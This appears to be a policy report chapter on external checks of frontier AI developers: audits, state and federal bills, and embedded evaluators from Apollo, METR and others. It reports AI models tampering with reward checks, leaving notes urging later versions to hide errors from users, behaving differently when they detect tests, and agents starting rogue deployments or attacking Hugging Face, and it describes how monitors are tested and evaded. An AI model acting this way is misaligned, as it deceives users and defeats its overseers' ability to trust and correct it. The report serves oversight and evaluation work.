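In the earlier example of the untested coding assistant, structural evidence would have shown only a sensible rule and the name of the person in charge of it. Access logs and an attempt to launch an untested model showed that the gate was defective and that the repair worked.

The reviewer also has to turn the framework into something measurable. The simplest method grades each commitment as it stands, but that leaves a lot to interpretation. A more thorough method breaks each commitment into controls, which are specific actions that someone either does or doesn't take. For example, if a company promises to keep its safety argument accurate after release, the controls might require it to assign two named staff to monitor the argument, review threats every quarter and hold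 a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls. A third method grades how mature each process is, from improvised to excellent, but it is expensive and companies rarely use it to check compliance.

Homewood and colleagues put these choices together into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
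| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Framework as written | Light set of controls | Full set of controls |
| Made public | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
| Effect on the company's plans | No delays | Some delays until it complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

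Outsiders would learn almost nothing under the minimalist package. An accountancy firm would read the organisation chart and the minutes, the company would announce that a review had taken place, and no release would have to wait for the result. The comprehensive package could plausibly have caught the defective gate, though perhaps 11 months late.

Homewood and colleagues expect the main benefit of reviews to be that companies follow their own frameworks more closely. They cite research from other fields which found that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Reviews might also ease competition a little by providing reliable evidence about rivals, which matters because some frameworks let a company relax its precautions if a rival has released a comparably risky model. These benefits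 seem plausible, but the evidence comes from industries with more settled rules than frontier AI.

The drawbacks are easier to document. Reviewers may learn where a company's security is weak, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take time from managers, lawyers and engineers. Staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a written record that the company knew about a danger could hurt it in court. A reviewer can also wrongly pass a company and create false confidence.

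Vague wording makes a wrong pass more likely. Anthropic's policy said in 2025 that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model. A reviewer cannot find a breach of that sentence, whatever the company does. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies write down the conditions that oblige them to consult experts, and that reviewers list every commitment too vague to test. The list would take little work to produce and would be useful to the board even if the review reached no conclusion.

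### Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois has enacted the first American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed, on 6 July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an independent third-party auditor every year and publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report.

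Auditors in Illinois must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which exist for company accounts but mostly not for frontier safety. Mondaq's summary describes the audits as examining model risks and mitigations, which sounds broader than checking compliance. But it mentions no state standard of acceptable risk, so auditors will probably measure a developer mainly against its own framework. The company with the 80-refusal rule would probably pass.

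California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the largest AI developers to undergo audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September 2026 he signed two laws that help build a supply of auditors instead. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

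*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the IVO framework before the final amendments. A seven-member commission would publish two kinds of standard for AI systems in general, not only frontier models. A minimum compliance standard would define what a system needs to satisfy state law. An advanced safety standard would identify systems that go well beyond that, and only auditors with the expertise to judge whether a system does so could become IVOs. Failing to meet a standard would not in itself make a company liable. The commission would review its standards at least once a year.

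The California laws do not appear to require any frontier developer to hire a verifier. They are also slow to take effect, even though Newsom ordered state agencies to hurry. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the criteria IVOs must meet and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the registry.

The recommendations Newsom unveiled on 18 November would make verification mandatory, but they bind no one unless the legislature acts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures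 and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked technical expertise. The state might also assign verifiers to companies itself.

This plan would at least deal with the 80-refusal framework, because the developer would no longer set its own pass mark. The state would have to set a better one, which would be hard.

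Homewood and colleagues note that the third draft of Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended that companies assess whether they will keep to their own frameworks, which a company can do without an outsider. The final code, published in July 2025, also asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Evaluators under the code test the model but do not audit the company, so they might discover the 15 dangerous answers without learning whether staff had followed the rules.

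### The FRONTIER Act requires both checks

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, is the most ambitious American attempt to combine the two checks. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If this Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The details below come from the version Obernolte introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Trahan has since revised.

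The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also need an IVO. The government could raise the tiers' money and computing power thresholds by regulation, but the bill doesn't let it lower them that way. If a company learned to build a dangerous model cheaply, only Congress could bring it into the upper tiers.

The compliance auditor doesn't need a licence but must have relevant competence, including experience of working with specialists in frontier safety. It has access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read documents on the premises and take no notes. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, describe and explain any material departures, and assess the internal controls, including whether the managers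 responsible for the framework have real power. An audit of paperwork could easily miss a lack of such power.

An IVO does the adequacy assessment continuously. The assessment covers models a company uses only internally as well as those it releases, so it would have covered the untested coding assistant.

The standard for the IVO is the oddest part of the bill. A developer achieves acceptable mitigation if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. On the most natural reading, this is an expected loss of $10 billion, and the model passes if its expected benefits are worth $50 billion. Few people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster from a nuclear power station. Verifiers would also have to estimate a model's economic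 benefits, which evaluation firms are not good at, and the developer will usually have the most optimistic figures.

Any standard has to weigh benefits somehow, and a rule of zero risk would forbid everything, as the bill's defenders could point out. But other regulators often set a limit on the risk itself. The bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce, who licenses the verifiers, 180 days to write minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary could use these to improve matters.

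### Getting and losing a verifier's licence

An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it will use
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how its methods will keep pace with changes in frontier development
- any subcontractors
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

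The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Read literally, the second condition requires something close to a guarantee. A strict official might license nobody for years, while a lenient one would license organisations whose plans merely look professional.

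Once hired, the IVO has a right to timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. This is much better than current practice, where reviewers often depend on what a company chooses to tell them. A developer could still dispute what an assessment reasonably needs, and the dispute could end up in court while the model stays in use.

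The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury resulting from the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its legal obligations cannot have committed wilful misconduct. The exception does not cover damage to property, so if a verifier knowingly approved an unsafe model, and the model then carried out a cyberattack that cost hospitals and banks $3 billion but injured nobody, the hospitals and banks could not sue the verifier.

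A good argument for some immunity is that no evaluation firm could pay for a catastrophe, which the bill defines as at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Few firms would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them, and insurers might refuse to cover them. But the bill could have protected firms by capping damages. Full immunity for property damage, even when the verifier lied, seems hard to justify.

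The threat of losing the licence is therefore the verifier's main reason to be careful. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departed from its plan so far that it can no longer do its job properly.
- A change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified fall short of the acceptable level.
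- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations as an IVO.

A verifier can avoid losing its license over a failed model if it spotted the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer didn't carry out. This gives it a strong reason to put its concerns in writing. It may also encourage verifiers to recommend everything they can think of, as doctors who fear lawsuits order too many tests, and a developer that receives 200 recommendations may struggle to identify the few that matter.

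Under the obsolescence rule, a verifier can lose its licence if its methods become outdated. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and has promoted this model across the country, considers this flexibility the bill's main strength. It argues that competing verifiers who can improve their methods, and can lose their licences, will keep up with the science better than rules fixed in a statute. They probably would, but verifiers tend to borrow methods from one another, so a new model that can recognise when someone is testing it could make all their methods obsolete at about the same time. The Under Secretary would then have to revoke every licence at once or leave the rule unenforced.

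Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make a company close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That is a fair criticism, because an IVO under this bill can recommend repairs but cannot itself hold up a release.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers over third-party audits, independent verification and related matters, and it is aimed at laws such as SB 315. If it passed in its original form, Illinois's audits might never begin. Large developers would instead undergo a similar federal audit, starting about a year after enactment.

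### Anthropic's draft and Gottheimer's bill

Anthropic's bill, still an early, private draft, also relies on outside evaluators, but it would register them with the Department of Commerce instead of licensing them. Baker Botts reports that evaluators would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and would have to tell the department about imminent dangers. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation.

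The draft builds on a framework Anthropic published in June 2026, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. An evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and be able to ask relevant questions. It would then publish a review of the report, covering how rigorous the analysis was, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company about the level of risk. The evaluator could publish almost anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

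That freedom to publish is the best feature of Anthropic's scheme, because a company can reduce a confidential finding to a brief mention but can do little about public criticism. The evaluator's access is narrower than in the FRONTIER Act, though. It could question the company but would have no general right to search its records, so it would depend on asking the right questions. In the 80-refusal example, it would probably notice the lax pass mark, since that would appear in the risk report, but it would be less likely to notice that staff had skipped the test.

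The American AI Security Act would have the government review models itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bill with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, and it is before two House committees. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before first deploying it or deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. The Trump administration's executive order of 2 June offers a voluntary version, which *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) said "lacks real teeth".

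Government reviewers have some clear advantages because they can use classified knowledge of how attackers work, have no clients to lose, and can make a company wait. But the reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and press accounts of the bill do not mention the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. The reviews would also take place just before deployment. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so such a review might have come too late. An IVO with continuous access to internal systems would have had a better chance of noticing them, if it had enough staff.

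### Whether there are enough verifiers

Every design in this section assumes that there are enough competent people to do the checking. The public evidence for this is thin and consists more of informed judgements than of counts of firms or staff. Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the specialist evaluation firms had limited capacity. Gottheimer, who is arguing for his own bill, says that outside testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently have doubts too, since their bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many licensed verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand.

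Few verifiers would be needed at first. Commentators expect about five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. If each needed a standing team of 20, which is a plausible guess, the country would need 100 verifiers. They would be hard to recruit because they would have to understand frontier models well enough to argue with the people who built them, and many people who can do that already work for those companies. The work would also grow with the number of models. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027, up from a handful today, and more than 200 by 2030.

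Compliance audits are easier to staff than adequacy assessments. Accountancy firms have plenty of people who can sample controls and interview staff, and they can hire a few specialists to interpret the technical evidence. A reasonable supply of auditors seems likely by 2028, when Illinois needs its first ones. For adequacy assessments, extra auditors cannot make up for the lack of good tests. The FRONTIER Act lets a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment, so a big firm could hold the licence and hire METR or Apollo Research for the difficult parts. But if every licence holder hired the same two or three specialists, licensing more firms would add very little capacity.

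*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, argues that long waits for a few assessors would effectively ban new developers. This seems mostly wrong about the FRONTIER Act, under which small companies don't need an IVO and large ones don't need a verifier's permission to release a model. A shortage is more likely to leave developers unchecked. Under the EU code, a company that finds no qualified evaluator can carry on without one. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer can deploy if the NSA misses its deadline. The FRONTIER Act's duty to retain an IVO begins only a year after the government licenses the first verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement", so if it never licenses one, the duty never begins.

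Under that last rule, one verifier that could take only one client would start a one-year deadline for all five companies. When the year ended, the other four would be breaking the law unless more verifiers had appeared. The Under Secretary would then face heavy pressure to license whoever had applied.

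## Evaluators who work inside the company

The audits required by Illinois do not begin until 2028, and the federal licence for verifiers has only been proposed in a bill. Meanwhile, some developers have started to let outside researchers work inside the company. These embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months and have access to internal systems, records or staff. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host them with roughly the access an employee has. No law requires either company to do this. The agreements they have made since then differ a good deal in what evaluators may see and whom they may talk to.

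### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators have mostly tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved version that the company is about to release. They have had anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days to do this. Only recently have they begun to review companies' risk reports and internal monitoring. On METR's list of its own risk assessments, every entry from March 2023 until late October 2025 concerned particular models, and these broader reviews appear only after that.

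Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the conclusion, but some of the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI.

One reason to place evaluators inside the company is that a model can do serious harm there long before its release. It might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case from the same year, in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited use by staff in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and restored it for some people only after writing new tests and adding monitoring that follows whole sequences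 of actions.

The danger depends on the company as well as the model. The same model is much safer at a company that monitors all its uses and investigates every alarm than at one that monitors half of them and has a backlog of alarms to investigate. An evaluator who has access only to the model cannot tell which kind of company it came from.

Apollo's last reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test and act differently afterwards. Better tests help only for a while. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one model may be easy for later models to recognise as artificial.

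The evidence on evaluation awareness is less one-sided than this suggests. OpenAI compared how models behave in tests and in real use, and found that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since one would expect a model to behave best when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Tests therefore still seem useful for comparing models, but they may not show how often a model will misbehave.

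Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of checks, and halfway through training the model starts tampering with the checks. The developer penalises the tampering, and a week later the developer's monitors find no more of it. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may now cheat in ways the monitors miss. Testing the finished model can't settle which, because it might get the same excellent score either way.

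An evaluator with the training records can at least look for the difference, in what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment. The evaluator might test checkpoints from before and after the penalty, read transcripts of the model's attempts, check which ones earned a reward, and ask how the developer responded to the warning signs. The possibility is plausible, since OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

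### What an embedded evaluator can see

A visiting auditor could ask for all these records, and the most thorough compliance reviews described earlier include system logs and the reviewer's own tests. But a visitor has to know what to ask for, and usually leaves before learning how the company really works.

In May 2026, a visiting evaluator probably wouldn't have thought to ask about the messages passing between OpenAI's supposedly separate agents. An evaluator working alongside the staff might have heard about them. An evaluator whose only job was to look for such things, and who didn't need the test to finish on time, would also have been more likely than OpenAI's own staff to pursue the matter.

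*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also argues that an outside evaluator who works on the company's own systems can see sensitive material under stronger controls than the company could apply if it sent the material out. The paper recommends starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It calls for continuous assessment, which would rule out most of the arrangements made so far.

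"Employee-level access" is a vague phrase because a new sales recruit and the head of a training team see very different things. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sensibly proposes defining it as access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. It also proposes that evaluators be able to speak candidly with relevant staff, one on one. The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and many people from evaluation organisations, want each company to host several organisations with different expertise.

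### Claims that the evaluator tries to refute

An evaluator with access to everything may not know where to begin, so Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify each one. The design covers loss of control through scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Apollo presents it as a minimal starting point that borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

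Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently in order to continue safely. "Subversion" here means any attempt by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors.

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
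3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Each claim needs different evidence. To test the first, an evaluator could search the training transcripts for attempts in which the model deceived someone and still earned a high reward. A few such cases among millions might not matter, but if they turned up regularly, that would be a strong reason to reject the claim. For the second, the evaluator would run their own tests on checkpoints from several stages of training. The third requires the logs of internal use and everything the monitors flagged. For the fourth, the evaluator could plant examples of subversive reasoning among ordinary transcripts and count how many the developer's monitors catch.

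A developer also cannot support the third claim without first supporting the fourth. If the monitors catch only half of the planted examples, an empty incident log is weak evidence that the model did not attempt subversion.

Refuting these claims is much easier than verifying them. One confirmed attempt at subversion disproves "never", but finding none in four months doesn't prove it. A failed search by a capable evaluator with the right records is still useful evidence, so this isn't a defect of the design. But readers of the eventual reports should treat a refutation as stronger evidence than a claim's survival.

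The exact wording matters too. When OpenAI adopted the four claims for its agreement with Apollo, the fourth became "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable", which could be true even if no monitoring is in place to detect it. The second claim also became narrower. It now says that strong tests do not elicit subversion, but leaves out what this suggests about the model's underlying tendencies. These abbreviations may be harmless, but a developer could satisfy the shorter claims more easily.

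The great advantage of this design over a compliance audit is that it examines the model's behaviour and not just the company's procedures. Its main drawback is that the evaluator checks only the claims somebody has made. For example, the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, which is not quite internal deployment, and targeted another company, so an evaluator who kept strictly to the third claim might have had to argue about whether the claim covered the attack. This design works best when the evaluator also has a broader right to investigate.

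### The arrangements so far

METR ran the largest early exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes down before it answers). Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast it was progressing. METR assessed whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

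This exercise was new in assessing companies rather than particular models, but it was more like a well-informed visit than embedding. Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so the public cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR's report also draws on a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which an embedded evaluator tried to defeat the company's internal monitoring.

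OpenAI hosted a pilot shortly after the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

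In three weeks, the two researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and wrote OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The pilot is the best evidence so far that embedding works, because two people with modest access found problems the company had missed, though the evidence would be stronger if someone had confirmed the repairs.

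Anthropic announced its first agreement on 18 September, with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and try to make the models misbehave. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that Anthropic said embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", observe models during training and speak directly to staff, but that the details were still being worked out. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this relationship with the open letter's conditions.

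Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more specific. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can examine risks, incidents and the company's practices, a much wider brief than Apollo's at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

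Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, and those in the middle tier receive more information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. CNA describes every partnership except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access, so in October Faculty did not yet seem to have the access Anthropic had described in September.

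OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for what it calls a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's announcement at length. The four organisations have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to test the four claims about subversion.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.
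- Transluce will examine the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after the main training, and look for gaps and possible improvements.
- Goodfire will place interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it computes, to help monitor and debug training runs.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's job looks a lot like contract work, and he seems to be right. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work could make the models safer, but a group that helps the training team debug its runs is closer to an operating team than to a monitor.

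According to UA.News, Apollo's team will see relevant code and datasets, as well as reinforcement learning results with rewards and available reasoning, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints itself. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

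| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Systems and records | Contact with employees | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR team, 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Best internal models, raw reasoning, information on use and monitoring | Company staff helped to work out the process | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI devices | Some technical staff; escorted on site | How good is the monitoring of internal agents? |
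| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Announced September 2026; investment planned over five years | "Comparable to an employee's", details unsettled | Direct, as announced | Do models behave as intended, and do safeguards hold? |
| METR at Anthropic | Six, announced October 2026 | Like those of internal risk teams, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Staff encouraged to share as with colleagues | Risks, incidents and company practices |
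| Apollo at OpenAI | Six, for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring records | Approved employees | Are the four claims about subversion true? |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase, agreed November 2026 | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | As the assessment requires | What misalignment have tests and monitors missed? |
| Transluce at OpenAI | First phase, agreed November 2026 | OpenAI's alignment evaluations | As the assessment requires | What do the evaluations leave out? |
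| Goodfire at OpenAI | First phase, agreed November 2026 | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | How can training runs be monitored and debugged? |

Embedded evaluations have grown quickly in scale. Assuming everyone works full time, the summer pilot at OpenAI took about six person-weeks, while Apollo's assessment will take about 100. xAI appears to have no public agreement of this kind yet, and Google and Meta appear to have none beyond their part in METR's pilot, although all three signed the White House Accord.

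### The promise of employee-level access

Amodei made Anthropic's pledge in an essay on 12 September, and Altman made OpenAI's the same day, speaking of "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced its four agreements two months later, it linked them to the White House Accord, which requires outside assessment but not employee-like access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He is glad that OpenAI is hosting the assessments voluntarily and with credible partners, but says they do not fulfil the pledge.

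Critics mainly object to OpenAI's control over which employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI selects them, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

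If the engineer who found the untested coding assistant in the earlier example worked at OpenAI, and her manager had done nothing about her report, she might approach an Apollo researcher working in the building. But Apollo could not hear her concerns in confidence, because it would first have to tell the company that she wanted to talk. Many engineers would then decide not to. She could still use an internal reporting channel or go to a regulator, but the evaluator would be of little use to her.

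Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She compared this to being an "employee" who has no Slack and can talk only to approved colleagues. OpenAI's announcement lists discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources available, but only as each evaluation requires.

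The missing Slack access probably matters more than most of the documents on offer. People write things in messages that they leave out of reports, such as that an alarm keeps going off and everybody ignores it. An evaluator who can search the messages can find problems that are missing from official records, without having to guess who knows about them.

Tomek Korbak makes a similar criticism. He was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him and two other safety employees. He wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors actually get employee-level access and are not just "hired to do a specific job". He thinks Altman overpromised and the company now wants to quietly back away from that promise.

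OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company for a formal statement about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

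This reply is partly convincing. Rewards and checkpoints are more useful than informal talk among staff for finding out whether training rewarded subversion, and Apollo will have both. OpenAI also has reasonable grounds for caution, since evaluators could carry its secrets to a rival, and a narrow first phase could lead to something better. But the lack of standards does not explain the approved list. By November, OpenAI had three examples it could have copied: the open letter had asked for direct, one-on-one conversations, METR had proposed private staff interviews, and Anthropic had told its employees to treat METR's team much like colleagues.

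Anthropic's terms come much closer to fulfilling the promise, at least for METR. They exclude model architecture, which is a real limit because some design features could affect how well anyone can monitor a model's reasoning. This description of the terms is also Anthropic's own, and METR did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. A better test of the terms will come when METR wants information that could embarrass Anthropic.

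### Resident inspectors at reactors and banks

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He argues that six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and will spend most of their time keeping up. He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the capability of the models.

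He is right about the volume. Evaluators can use AI models to search the records, but these would often be the models under examination or closely related ones. Still, nuclear power shows that a small resident team can be worth having. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at power reactors since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. It has generally reassigned them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

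Two resident inspectors can be enough at a nuclear plant because specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine particular systems, and the residents compare what they see every day with detailed technical conditions in the plant's licence. The plant also changes slowly. METR's team at Anthropic has no such list of conditions and no regional office to send specialists, and the models change every few months, so it needs more people than a reactor's resident team does.

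The inspectors' legal position is the more important difference. Federal regulations require a nuclear plant's owner to give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. The owner must also ensure that staff don't announce an inspector's arrival. The owner cannot negotiate this access down, and the NRC can order a plant that breaks the rules to shut down.

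Bank examiners have similar powers and far more people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long kept resident teams at the largest banks and generally rotates the examiner in charge every five years. By law, examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. In 2012 The New York Times reported that about 70 OCC staff and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked at JPMorgan Chase.

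Residents can look in the wrong place even when they are numerous and have legal powers. None of those 110 or so people were stationed in JPMorgan's chief investment office, where a set of trades lost more than $6 billion that year. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel over several years while the NRC had inspectors on site. Workers found the hole during repairs in 2002.

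Residents in both industries at least had the right to inspect, and could go back with harder questions afterwards. An embedded evaluator at a frontier developer has only the access its contract gives it. If OpenAI refused to add somebody to the approved list, Apollo could object and perhaps publish the objection, but it could not compel OpenAI to add them. A licensing law could change this by making access a condition of the licence, as it is for reactors. Among the current American proposals, the SAFE AI Act's plan for government evaluators inside the companies comes closest to this.

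## Monitors imposed by a regulator or a court

An embedded evaluator can see only what the developer has agreed to show. A regulator or court can overcome this limit by imposing a monitor, usually after the company has been accused of breaking the law. A legal order defines the monitor's task. The company pays the monitor but cannot dismiss them, and the monitor reports to the authority that ordered the appointment.

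No regulator or court is known to have imposed such a monitor on a developer over the safety of its frontier models. Meta must have an assessor, but only for user privacy. The useful evidence therefore comes from privacy, casinos and corporate crime.

### From the order to the end of the appointment

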